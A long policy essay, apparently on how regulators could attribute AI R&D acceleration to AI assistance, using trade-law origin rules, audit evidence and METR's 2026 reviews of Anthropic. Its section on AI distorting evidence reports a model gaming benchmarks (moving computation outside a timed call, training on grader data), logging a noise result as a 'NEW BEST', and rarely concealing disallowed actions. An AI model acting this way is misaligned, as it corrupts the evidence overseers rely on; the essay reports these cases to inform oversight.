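The evidence on code is more relevant. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, looked for traces of coding agents in about 12,800 projects created after August 2025. They estimated that 72% to 76% of these projects used agents, compared with 26% to 33% of older ones. Many of the new projects were tools for AI agents, so people are already using coding agents to improve AI coding. The sample covers only projects with some following and at least 5,000 lines of code, and a trace shows that somebody used an agent but not how much the agent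 contributed.

*Engineering Signals of Human–AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (Li, Ye and Olowoniyi, 2026) counts the changes accepted by vLLM and SGLang, two free programs that AI developers depend on to run language models efficiently. vLLM accepted 38 changes a month in 2023 and 797 a month between January 2025 and June 2026. SGLang's monthly count has grown almost as much since that project began. Accounts registered as bots wrote fewer than 0.2% of the changes, and Li and colleagues conclude that people drove the growth.

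That conclusion doesn't follow, because most AI-written code enters a project under a person's name. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched more than 180 million code repositories for several kinds of trace and found 850,157 commits (saved changes) involving Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Searching only for the agent's own account would have found 3.3% of them. Even the full count is a lower bound, since some popular tools leave almost no mark in a project's history. Li and colleagues acknowledge that such records cannot reveal AI authorship. The number of contributors also rose steadily at both projects, so AI may have written most of the new code or little of it.

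### How quickly methods spread

METR (2026) has examined one small field where almost every step is public. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants compete to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as fast as possible on eight chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold speedup. METR (2026) sorted the records by where the idea came from:

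| Origin of the idea | Speedup | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Taken directly from a paper or software library | 6.7× | 55% |
| Adapted from existing work with significant changes | 3.0× | 32% |
| Invented in the speedrun | 1.6× | 14% |

Developers also adopt methods from outside. Muon, a method for updating a model's weights during training, set a training speedrun record in late 2024. Moonshot AI used it to train Kimi K2, a Chinese model released in July 2025 that is much larger than the one in the speedrun. GLM-4.5 was also trained with Muon.

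Four recent records credit an AI agent alongside a person. METR judged all four ideas fairly shallow, though one agent found that the software had been silently ignoring a setting, a problem people had missed for months. Four records are too few to show whether agents have shallower ideas than people. METR could not tell how much the human partners had directed the agents, even though all the code was public. A regulator tracing the origin of a method inside a frontier model would usually have far less information.

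Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anybody can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its index. That lag includes the time followers need to get chips and train their models, so an idea that requires only a few lines of code may spread faster.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the effects of shared and private methods using 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated how test scores depended on training compute, release period and developer. Improvements shared across the field between the first and last periods were equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute, or roughly 3.5-fold a year. Private methods mattered too, although compute explained 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier.

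A regulator could use this method to estimate how much of a developer's efficiency came from the field, but the part common to all developers includes discoveries made by AI as well as by people. The method also gives each developer one fixed advantage for the whole period. If a developer's agents gave it a growing lead, the method would count that growth in the unexplained remainder, along with luck and specialisation. This was a smaller problem for Mertens and colleagues than it would be for a regulator today, because their data end before coding agents became common.

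### This developer without AI, or the whole field without it

The drafter has to specify who stops using AI in the counterfactual. Under a developer-only counterfactual, one company stops using AI in its research while everyone else continues, so the company still benefits from AI contributions made elsewhere. Under a field-wide counterfactual, nobody uses AI to develop AI, so those outside contributions disappear too.

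A formula in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a leading and a following country, makes the difference easy to calculate:

follower's pace = own research + δ × (leader's level − follower's level)

Here δ is the rate at which knowledge spreads. Suppose a leading company gains 10 points a year, a follower's own research adds 5, and δ is 0.5 a year. The follower settles 10 points behind, where copying adds another 5 points a year and both companies advance at the same pace. Then AI agents double the leader's pace to 20 points a year, while the follower uses no AI.

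| Years after the leader speeds up | Gap, in points | Follower's pace, in points a year | AI's share, developer-only | AI's share, field-wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 17.9 | 13.9 | 0% | 28% |
| 2 | 22.6 | 16.3 | 0% | 39% |
| 3 | 25.5 | 17.8 | 0% | 44% |

The follower's pace eventually doubles although its staff never use AI agents. AI caused the whole increase under the field-wide counterfactual but none of it under the developer-only counterfactual. Ordering the follower to stop using AI would have no effect.

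The two answers also differ for companies that use a lot of AI. The developer whose model went from 100 to 120 would have gained 10 points without its own AI assistance, so its own AI accounts for 50% of the gain. If 3 of those 10 points depended on other organisations' AI, the model would have gained only 7 points in a year without AI anywhere, and AI's share would be 65%. A statute that applied when AI caused at least 60% of the gain would cover this developer only if the counterfactual excluded other organisations' AI too.

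If five developers' agents all find the same improvement, each company could truthfully argue that it would have picked it up from the others within months. A counterfactual that removes only one developer's AI therefore attributes little of the gain to any company's AI, much as neither of two attackers is a but-for cause of a death that either would have caused alone.

Secrecy would narrow the difference. If leading developers published less and protected their models better, δ would fall and followers would inherit less.

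The developer-only counterfactual is better for an order addressed to one company because it matches what the order can change. Field-wide estimates suit an international agreement or a levy on the whole industry. Anthropic's clause sets its baselines "without significant AI contributions" but does not specify whose contributions.

### How outside help gets into the baseline

Outside AI can also raise the rate that a rule treats as normal. Suppose the follower adopts AI agents two years after the leader did, and its pace jumps to 24 points a year. That is 2.4 times its original pace of 10. A regulator might instead compare it with the follower's last rate before it adopted agents, on the grounds that the company was using no AI then. But the leader's AI had already raised that rate to 16.3, so the increase would be only 1.5-fold and would not meet a twofold threshold.

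A baseline period should therefore end when AI begins to contribute much to the field, regardless of how much the developer itself used AI. The date is debatable, but commits attributed to AI agents provide a rough marker. Khosravani and Mockus detected about 75,000 of them in December 2024 and about 320,000 a month by mid-2025. A period running through the end of 2024 would contain relatively little work by agents, though many programmers were already using AI to complete lines of code.

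### How customs officials assign an origin

Trade law has long used rules of origin to decide which country a product comes from, and so which tariff applies, when many countries helped to make it. Apple's iPhone is one such product, and in 2010 the economists Yuqing Xing and Neal Detert published a breakdown of its 2009 manufacturing cost. Each phone cost $178.96 to make. Assembly in China accounted for $6.50 and parts for $172.46, including $60.60 for parts from Japanese suppliers and $22.96 for parts from South Korean ones.

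American customs officials often use a test called substantial transformation, which asks whether work in a country produced an article with a new name, character or use. A phone is plainly a different article from a pile of chips, screens and screws, so an official could reasonably treat the whole $178.96 as Chinese. (How much assembly is enough is a frequent subject of dispute.)

Many trade agreements use a change of tariff classification to decide where a product originates, because it is more predictable. Customs authorities share a numbered catalogue of goods, in which processors and memory chips fall under heading 85.42 and phones under 85.17. Foreign chips that go into a phone therefore change heading, which can be enough for the phone to count as originating where it was assembled. Parts made specially for phones may already fall under 85.17, so they would not meet a rule that requires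 a new heading.

Agreements often allow a few failures of this kind, typically up to 10% of the product's value, which for this phone is about $17.90 of parts.

A value-content rule uses money instead:

regional value content = (transaction value − value of non-originating materials) / transaction value

The transaction value is broadly the price of the finished product, and non-originating materials are the parts from outside the region. If the factory sold the phone at cost, the Chinese content would be (178.96 − 172.46) / 178.96, or 3.6%.

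That figure changes greatly if the agreement allows cumulation, which lets a producer count materials from other member countries as its own. China, Japan and South Korea all belong to the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, which usually requires at least 40% regional content. If the Japanese and Korean parts qualified, non-originating materials would fall to $88.90 and regional content would rise to 50.3%. Depending on the rule, the same phone counts as wholly Chinese, 3.6% Chinese or about half regional.

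Cumulation, or counting other companies' AI work toward the threshold, involves the same kind of choice as the two counterfactuals. A rule that judges one developer excludes that work, while a rule that judges the whole field includes it.

### A bill of materials for a model

Suppose a developer spends 70 on compute for training and experiments, 20 on staff and 10 on running AI agents, for a total of 100. If AI usage is treated as the non-originating materials, the content that does not come from AI is (100 − 10) / 100, or 90%, so the model has 10% AI content. A rule with a 10% tolerance would disregard all of that AI content.

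Now suppose that people would have charged 40 for the work the agents did. The total becomes 70 + 20 + 40 = 130, and AI content is 40 / 130, or 31%. The developer paid 10 for the agents' work, and 40 is an estimate of what it would have paid without AI. Neither figure is quite right. Pricing AI at cost makes its share fall as it gets cheaper, even if it does the same work. If the agents' price halved, AI content would drop to 5 / 95, or about 5%. Pricing AI at wages overstates its value whenever the developer would not have paid people to do all of the work, as with the researcher's 20 plots.

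The developer in this example probably runs its own model, so it isn't billed for the 10. When one branch of a company sells to another, customs officials check whether the price is close to what unrelated companies would charge each other. A regulator could similarly use the price the developer charges its customers.

Neither calculation counts outside help. Suppose an AI agent at another company discovers and publishes a training method that cuts this developer's compute bill from 90 to 70. The developer's AI content rises from 10 / 120, or 8%, to 10 / 100, or 10%, but only because the total is smaller. If the regulator credited the saving of 20 to AI, the share would be 30 / 120, or 25%.

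Under the World Trade Organization's rules on customs valuation, if a buyer gives a manufacturer foreign design work for free, the value of that work may have to be added to the price of the goods. Designs in the public domain add only the cost of obtaining copies. By that standard, a published discovery that halves the cost of training would be valued at about the cost of downloading it.

### Counting compute back to the last person

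*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) counts computation instead of using prices. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who advocates strict limits on advanced AI, wants legal caps on the compute used to train and run models, and an appendix explains how to count it. The total covers every computation that could have changed the model's output, including data preparation. If an input came from another AI model, the total also includes the computation behind that model, and so on back to the point where a person made "a significant change to the input".

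Suppose a developer trains a model with 4 × 10²⁴ operations, using text written by an open-weight model. Writing the text took 10²⁴ operations, and training the open-weight model took 5 × 10²⁵. The developer would normally report only 4 × 10²⁴. Aguirre's tally adds all three amounts to get 5.5 × 10²⁵, almost 14 times as much. It includes all the computation used to train the free model, which the budget misses.

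The tally is much harder to apply to an idea. If an engineer pastes an agent's ten-line improvement into the training code unchanged, the tally appears to include all the compute behind the model that wrote it, perhaps 10²⁶ operations. If she rewrites the ten lines, her change may count as significant, and the tally then excludes all of that compute. The successor improves by the same amount either way. Aguirre's test for where to stop counting resembles substantial transformation and is just as likely to produce disputes.

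Aguirre also excludes trial models that people discard using their own judgement, but presumably not those that an AI agent discards. On that reading, all 700 of Karpathy's experiments would count if the agent had chosen the winners, and far fewer would count if he had chosen them himself. The tally therefore depends partly on who makes the decisions, which is useful to a regulator concerned about human control. But a developer could reduce its tally by having somebody click "reject" on results that the agent had already ranked.

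Aguirre recommends including a computation unless there is clear reason to think it had no influence. That caution makes sense for a safety cap but would be unworkable in a rule about AI assistance, because almost every developer uses open-source software that contains some agent-written code, and the tally would have to include the models that wrote it.

Reuse of a model also leads to counting the same computation more than once. If 1,000 developers train on text from the same open-weight model, each tally includes the model's full 5 × 10²⁵ training operations, and the tallies together include 5 × 10²⁸, even though the training run happened only once. This does not affect Aguirre's caps, because each applies only to the computation behind one model. A rule that requires shares to add up to 100% would have to divide the original run among the model's users, and every new user would change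 everyone else's share.

### What a rule on AI assistance can borrow

Rules of origin work for phones because each screen has a supplier and an invoice and goes into only one phone. An idea from a paper has no invoice, and any number of developers can use it without using it up. A value-content test therefore fails, as would any attempt to assign each user a fair share of a shared discovery. A classification test works little better. Even with a catalogue of research products, an agent's optimizer would still be classified as an optimizer however much a researcher improved it.

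The tolerance is worth copying because it would spare a regulator from investigating thousands of small pieces of AI-written code. The rule would need to define "small" by the code's effect on the successor and add these effects together, since small improvements compound.

Some outside inputs are also distinct enough that a developer could declare their origin, as an importer does for parts. The developer knows which open-weight model it started from, which models generated its synthetic data and which datasets it bought.

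NeurIPS has tried something similar with people's writing. It requested version histories for 123 suspect position papers from before and after the use of AI, along with evidence that AI had added no new substance. It expects such audit trails to become routine. A large AI company could keep these records for its own methods, but a graduate student who posts a useful trick online has no reason to. Tracing every idea to its source is therefore impractical, which counts against using the field-wide counterfactual in a rule for one company.

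The developer-only counterfactual needs less information because the regulator only has to separate what the developer's own AI found from what came from outside, without knowing whether the outsiders used AI. The developer could list the changes that contributed most to its efficiency and show where it got each one. The statute would have to treat a contractor's or subsidiary's AI work as the developer's own. Otherwise, the developer could outsource the work and count the results as outside contributions.

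Independent discovery needs a separate rule. Suppose a developer's agents find a method in March that adds 3 points to the successor model, and a rival publishes the same method in July. A strict but-for calculation made in December would give the developer's AI no credit, because the developer would have had the method by then anyway. The statute could instead count only the outside research available on the day the developer adopted the method. The AI would then receive credit for all 3 points, and the developer could not escape the rule just because its competitors' agents were nearly as fast.

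## Detecting and deterring false attribution

A developer that must report the causes of its capability gains can misreport them. No developer is publicly known to have done so to stay under a threshold, though few outsiders could find out. Customs officers and tax inspectors have dealt with the same incentive to misreport for decades, and their experience gives some idea of how common false attribution would become.

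### How a developer could misstate the cause

| Misstatement | What would reveal it | What is documented | What is only possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crediting people with an AI agent's idea | Agent transcripts that contain the idea before the researcher's first note on it | A company assigned credit by interviewing its own staff | Deliberate false credit |
| Crediting compute or data | Last year's method, retrained with this year's chips or data, falls short of the claimed gain | Developers train on text that AI wrote | Entering AI's work as a data purchase |
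| Choosing benchmarks or breakpoints | The result changes when somebody else chooses | Results vary widely with the choice | Choosing in order to pass |
| Keeping the strongest model internal | Staff use a model that is missing from the index | Staff use strong models months before customers do | Withholding a model to lower the measured gain |
| Moving AI work to a contractor or affiliate | Finished methods arrive from a firm with few researchers and a large AI bill | Nothing | All of it |

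Wrongly crediting people for an AI's contribution is probably the easiest false attribution to make, and it doesn't require dishonesty. A researcher may read an agent's suggestion, propose it at a meeting days later and sincerely believe it was hers. When Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview, it interviewed the people involved and concluded that the gains it could identify came from human research. It called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly", because the details were sensitive.

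Anthropic also investigated early claims by staff that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. Each contribution turned out to be real but smaller or different in kind, and in some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. The company acknowledged that it had followed up only the positive claims. Such selective checking can undercount AI's contributions even when every check is honest. Suppose AI agents and people each made 10 contributions, and first reports credit the wrong side 20% of the time. Two AI contributions are credited to people and two human ones to AI, so the totals are still 10 and 10. If the company rechecks only the contributions credited to AI, it corrects two errors and leaves the other two, and the totals become 8 for AI and 12 for people.

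Synthetic data allows a similar false attribution. Mythos Preview was trained partly on synthetic data from other models, which is ordinary practice. Someone attributing capability gains could credit the gains from such text to data and leave out the AI that wrote it.

A developer can get the answer it prefers about its pace without falsifying a score, by running several reasonable analyses and publishing only one. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's November 2026 estimate of Anthropic's acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. Anthropic handled this well in April, when it published the results for all three of its breakpoints.

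Leaving out internal models also changes the result. Infobae reports that Anthropic had published a speedup of 1.7 times, while METR's figure, which included newer unreleased models, was 1.9. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that with only the public models, one could argue that Mythos Preview was a single step and the pace had otherwise stayed the same. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy requires its Risk Reports to cover an unreleased model only if the company determines that it could pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones. At a minimum, this includes any model the company deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research. A model that speeds up hundreds of researchers who stay in charge of the work would not automatically be covered, although it could account for most of an acceleration.

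### Claiming too much for AI

Companies also have reasons to exaggerate AI's role, because customers buy tools that seem to speed up work and investors pay for growth. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) notes that Anthropic was preparing its stock-market debut while METR examined its data. The company had publicised the eightfold rise in its engineers' merged code earlier that year, though with a caveat about what the figure measured.

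Overclaiming has led to penalties outside AI development. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, over false statements about their use of AI. The two firms paid $400,000 in total.

Developers have an incentive to overstate AI's role to investors and understate it to the regulator, and they can do both at once. The statute could require a developer to file its public statements about AI's role alongside its attribution evidence and explain any differences. Often there will be a good explanation, since AI can write 80% of a developer's code but cause only 20% of its capability gain. But a developer that tells shareholders AI doubled its research pace, and tells the regulator AI made no difference, has misled one of them.

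### Parallels in customs and tax

A developer that moved its agents to an affiliate and bought back the finished methods would be disguising the methods' origin, much as some honey traders did with their product. After the United States imposed heavy duties in 2001 on Chinese honey it judged unfairly cheap, some traders shipped the honey through other Asian countries and relabelled it, a practice called transshipment. In 2013 federal prosecutors charged two honey companies and five people over schemes that had allegedly evaded more than $180 million in duties.

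In a 2004 paper, the economists Raymond Fisman and Shang-Jin Wei measured tax evasion without identifying individual evaders, by comparing Hong Kong's records of exports to mainland China with China's records of the same imports. The gap grew by about 3% for each percentage point increase in the tax rate. It was also larger where a closely related product carried a lower tax, which suggests that importers were relabelling goods. A regulator could similarly compare a developer's account of its AI use with records kept by cloud providers and contractors, which have less reason to lie.

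Tax breaks for research give companies a reason to label other spending as research. China cut the corporate tax rate from 25% to 15% for firms whose research spending passed a set share of sales. Zhao Chen, Zhikuo Liu, Juan Carlos Suárez Serrato and Daniel Yi Xu estimated in a 2021 paper that relabelled expenses made up 24.2% of the research spending these firms reported. Administrative expenses dropped at the qualifying threshold, which was one sign of relabelling. If a statute capped research uplift at 1.5, a cluster of results at 1.4 would be similarly suspicious, as would sudden growth in work that the developer classifies as "general productivity".

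Britain's research tax reliefs show the value of checking claims at random. The tax authority, HMRC, had estimated that error and fraud made up less than 5% of the reliefs' cost. After examining a random sample of claims, it raised the estimate for 2020–21 to 16.7%, or about £1.13 billion. The figure includes honest mistakes, and claimants can stretch the definition of research more easily than they could falsify a compute log. Still, the claimants were thousands of ordinary companies, and inspectors had missed most of the error and fraud because they looked mainly where they expected to find it.

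### What an outside reviewer found in May 2026

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) is the best public example of an outsider checking a developer's evidence on AI research. METR examined the argument in Anthropic's February 2026 report that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. It agreed with that conclusion and found the summaries it checked generally consistent with what Anthropic told it privately, but it found the report's own evidence inadequate.

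The argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 45% had to give the same answer as someone who put it at 1%. The survey's title and opening line stated that the answers would help decide whether the model had crossed a threshold, and one table covered capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR thought this framing could push answers downwards.

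Five of the 16 respondents initially gave an answer other than "Unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never answered the question directly. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, but saw only summaries of the conversations. The selective follow-up has the same flaw as rechecking only the credit given to AI. When Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Mythos Preview, it skipped the follow-ups, although it suspected they would have lowered the numbers.

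METR saw a good deal of material that the public could not, including the survey questions, an internal review and some results of Anthropic's monitoring for acceleration. It also had five redacted passages and answers to more than two dozen questions from an earlier review. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review but did not, and it redacted nothing. METR published a second version, which dropped two criticisms because METR expected Anthropic to correct the report.

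Evidence from outside the company finally persuaded METR. METR had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and months of public use had produced no credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. An attribution test could not use that kind of evidence, because the public can see what a released model can do but not what it contributed to its successor. In a dispute over attribution, a reviewer with the same access would have had to rely on evidence that METR considered too weak.

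### When AI systems distort the evidence

Even an honest developer may have misleading records, because AI agents produce many of them. Anthropic found two new forms of cheating when it tested Mythos Preview on research tasks. In one task, the model had to speed up code that trains a language model, and its score depended on how long a particular call took. It moved all the relevant computation into a function that ran outside the timed call, so the measured time covered little more than looking up a stored answer. In a forecasting task, it found the test data that the grader would use and trained its forecasting model on them. Anthropic used automated checks to flag suspicious transcripts, excluded the flagged attempts from the scores, and had people review every attempt that set a top score.

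A third case came from ordinary work, when a user asked the model to make a program faster. After finishing, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most of them on identical code, with names such as "grind" and "finalgrind". The typical time was about 7.58 microseconds. The model recorded a time of 7.473, about two standard deviations lower, as "NEW BEST". If the noise is normally distributed, 160 runs of unchanged code should produce three or four results that low. Anyone who trusted the log would have credited AI with a 1.4% improvement that did not exist.

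Mistakes can do the same damage. In another session, Mythos Preview read a training run's target instead of its progress and reported that the run had finished at 100% of its target.

These cases all made AI look more useful than it was. A model could also hide a contribution, which would help a developer stay below a threshold, but there is no public report of this. Anthropic has seen rare cases of models taking clearly disallowed actions and, even more rarely, seeming to conceal them. Version 3.4 of its policy warns that once AI automates research, it may also do much of the analysis behind risk assessments. Anthropic therefore recommends that developers then apply very high standards of evidence and consider whether AI systems have manipulated much of the key evidence.

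### Remedies

**Activity logs.** Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development work once it crosses its threshold, and to have AI analyse them. For attribution, the logs need to start earlier, because a regulator has to know what happened before the crossing. They should record what each agent proposed, when, and who adopted it. Each entry can include a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so that altering an old entry creates a mismatch, and the developer can deposit the latest fingerprint with the regulator every week. This protects entries from later editing but does not ensure that they were true when written. If AI analyses the logs, people should recheck a random sample of its work, because the model may be judging its own contributions.

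**Random audits.** Suppose a developer lists the 40 changes that most improved its successor model, and an auditor investigates 10 chosen at random. If 8 of the 40 have false origins, the auditor has a 92% chance of drawing at least one. If investigators recognise a false origin only half the time, the chance of catching the developer falls to about 67%. With only 2 false entries, it is 44% even if investigators recognise every false origin they examine. At those odds, a developer that cares only about money would cheat unless the penalty exceeded about 2.3 times what it stood to gain. The auditor should give large changes a higher chance of selection, because one false entry may account for most of the model's improvement.

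To check where a gain came from, a developer can retrain its model without a particular change, or retrain last year's recipe with this year's compute. In the running example, doubling the training compute should add about 4.5 points to the old recipe. A developer that credits its larger training run with 15 of its 20 points has to explain the 10.5 points beyond that. Such runs are good at exposing false credit to compute or purchased data. They cannot show whether a person or an AI agent thought of a method, because the method works equally well either way.

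Under Anthropic's policy, a full external reviewer must have no financial interest in the company and sees the Risk Report with only legally required redactions. The reviewer must also say publicly whether the published redactions were reasonable. However, Anthropic selects the reviewer, with the approval of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Reviewers also depend on companies for access. METR acknowledges on its *Featured Research* page that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens. The terms of reviews also vary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's own report, and Anthropic could veto the result. After METR's far deeper investigation between August and October 2026, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

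Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit. In an experiment, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories cut their pollution. A regulator could likewise assign reviewers to AI developers and pay the reviewers from a levy, although few people are yet qualified to do the work.

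Anthropic lets staff report breaches of its policy anonymously, promises to protect them from retaliation, and shares its unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, who could notice a false account of a gain. But breach reports go to recipients within the company, and the researcher who received credit for an agent's idea has the least reason to complain. A statute should let staff go directly to the regulator, even if they have signed a confidentiality agreement. It could also offer rewards, as American securities law does, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of large penalties.

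Every other remedy fails if the developer keeps no records to inspect, so a rule on AI assistance could attribute any undocumented part of a capability gain to AI. If records attribute 60% of a gain to people and compute and 25% to AI, the undocumented 15% would raise AI's share to 40%. Similarly, American companies must keep records to support a research tax credit and can lose the credit without them. Because the presumption applies only to the undocumented part, it is narrower than placing the whole burden of proof on the developer. It would need a small allowance for informal work, such as conversations that people don't normally record. It would also give dishonest developers a reason to invent records, so the random audits would have to check that the records are genuine.

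## Applying the whole test: Anthropic, April to November 2026

Anthropic is the only developer publicly known to have run both tests on its own progress and then let outsiders repeat the work with its internal data. Between April and November 2026, its answer changed from "no" to "yes". Progress sped up over those months, but the answer may have changed partly because of a different reading of the same clause.

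### April: a bend that people caused

The size test was already arguable in April, when Anthropic's slope ratios for Mythos Preview were between 1.86 and 4.3. The company therefore based its "no" on attribution. It cited interviews with staff and said that AI discoveries staff had at first thought large were modest, that the uplift was too small to double progress, and that any AI help must have come from earlier models.

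The interviews were the most important evidence. In a system card passage quoted by Forecasting AI Futures, Anthropic wrote that the people involved had made the advances without significant help from the models of the time, which were from an earlier, less capable generation. Outside reviewers received more detail about the advances than the public did. The interviews are decent evidence of who had the main ideas, but weaker evidence of whether AI-written code let staff test those ideas sooner, because a researcher explaining where an idea came from may not think to mention who wrote the training script.

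Other observers also suggested causes unrelated to AI assistance. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, guessed that Anthropic had scaled up or improved its pre-training. Todd warned in May that the bend depended on one model, and that a one-off increase in compute could have produced it. He also guessed that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks than Epoch's, which depends more on mathematics at the top end. He thought coding skills mattered more for starting a feedback loop, so he advised watching Anthropic's index most closely.

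Greenblatt doubted the staff survey too. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he took a fourfold gain to mean that Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its present AI tools and losing them but having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. He considered it very unlikely that the models were worth that much. His doubt supported the company's conclusion, since a smaller uplift makes it even less likely that AI had doubled progress.

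### Summer: the estimates rise

Claude Opus 5 made the one-off explanation harder to defend in July, because it stayed on the steeper line that began with Mythos Preview rather than returning towards the old one. Staff estimates also rose. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the October figure, about 12, was double what staff had claimed with Mythos 5 a few months earlier, which implies about 6 for Mythos 5, up from 4 in March.

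Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased model the company calls Model 2. Anthropic still concluded that its research was not moving twice as fast as it would without AI. It was less confident in that conclusion than before because, as Benzinga (2026) reports, its most concrete tests had begun to saturate.

Anthropic's account of the cause changed more than its estimate of the size. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speedup, but believed that its models had been a key factor in the faster trends continuing.

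Both beliefs can be true. Suppose a developer normally gains 7 points in half a year. In the first half of a fast year it gains 13, with 5 of the 6 extra points coming from a method that people invented and 1 from AI. In the second half it gains 13 again, but now the method adds only 1 extra point and AI adds 5. The method caused most of the initial acceleration, and AI was the main reason it continued. AI accounts for half of the extra points over the whole year but five-sixths of them in the second half, so a rule based on AI's share has to specify the period.

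In May, METR had found Anthropic's evidence inadequate but accepted its conclusion. It disagreed with the company about the July models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but treats it as plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR had seen a private version of the August report and concluded that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

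Zinner reports that METR calculated an implied speedup of 1.97 from figures in the private version. In the public version, Anthropic had put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". That statement was accurate, but 1.97 is only about 1.5% below 2, and no capability index can measure progress that finely. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July.

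The speedups in the system cards also rose, from at least 1.5 in the September card for Claude Opus 5.5 to about 1.7 in the card for Claude Haiku 5.5, as cited by thezvi. Both are below the 1.97 that METR derived from the private report. The most likely reason is that the private figures covered stronger models, since METR gave the same reason for its later estimate exceeding the Haiku card's.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

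METR's staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. They saw records of training and compute, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for future models, and they interviewed researchers. The AI systems behind the newest figures included Model 2 and two successors, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October.

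For the size test, the public evidence in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the company's own version of Epoch's index. Scores had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae reports that METR's overall estimate, for well-specified tasks, put the pace in October 2026 at about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. This is a much better measurement than April's because it covers a full year and several frontier models, whereas the steepest April ratio came from a two-month slope.

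METR also found that Anthropic had apparently made as much benchmark progress in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. That is a ratio of 2.0 rather than 1.9, but the longer baseline probably inflates it. If Anthropic had followed the industry's pace on Epoch's figures, at 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and 15.5 after, its progress over the two years from October 2023 would average about 13.7 points a year. Measuring against that average instead of 15.5 raises any ratio by about 13%. Anthropic's clause refers to the fastest extended rate, so the baseline that starts in March 2024 fits it better.

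METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It estimated that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but cautioned that the figure was uncertain, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. Ruling out training compute removes the simplest alternative explanation, that a developer passed the size test by buying far more chips for its final training runs. The remaining alternatives are chips for experiments, new staff and purchased data. If METR's estimate is right, together they explain only about a fifth of the acceleration.

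The 80% is an estimate for October 2026, while the 1.9 is an average since October 2025. METR thought AI's contribution had grown over time, so AI's share of the whole year's acceleration was probably lower. In the half-year example, the corresponding shares were 83% and 50%.

Anthropic's researchers used AI mainly as an assistant. METR judged that the models could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on their own, though it saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. The large effects in this case therefore came from assistance, and on Anthropic's own index no part of the research was fully automated.

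The staff estimate of 12 came from informal polls on Slack. METR considered these very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because one person's uplift is not the same as the company's. The estimate is at least consistent with the other figures. An uplift of 12 gives a progress multiplier of 12^0.19, or about 1.6, using the exponent of 0.19 that Anthropic's April figures imply. If staff overestimated by the same factor of 1.5 as the programmers in METR's 2025 trial, the true uplift would be 8 and the multiplier about 1.5.

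#### The redactions

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's text, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR shared its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR lists the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss, and quotes Anthropic's explanation that the redactions protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

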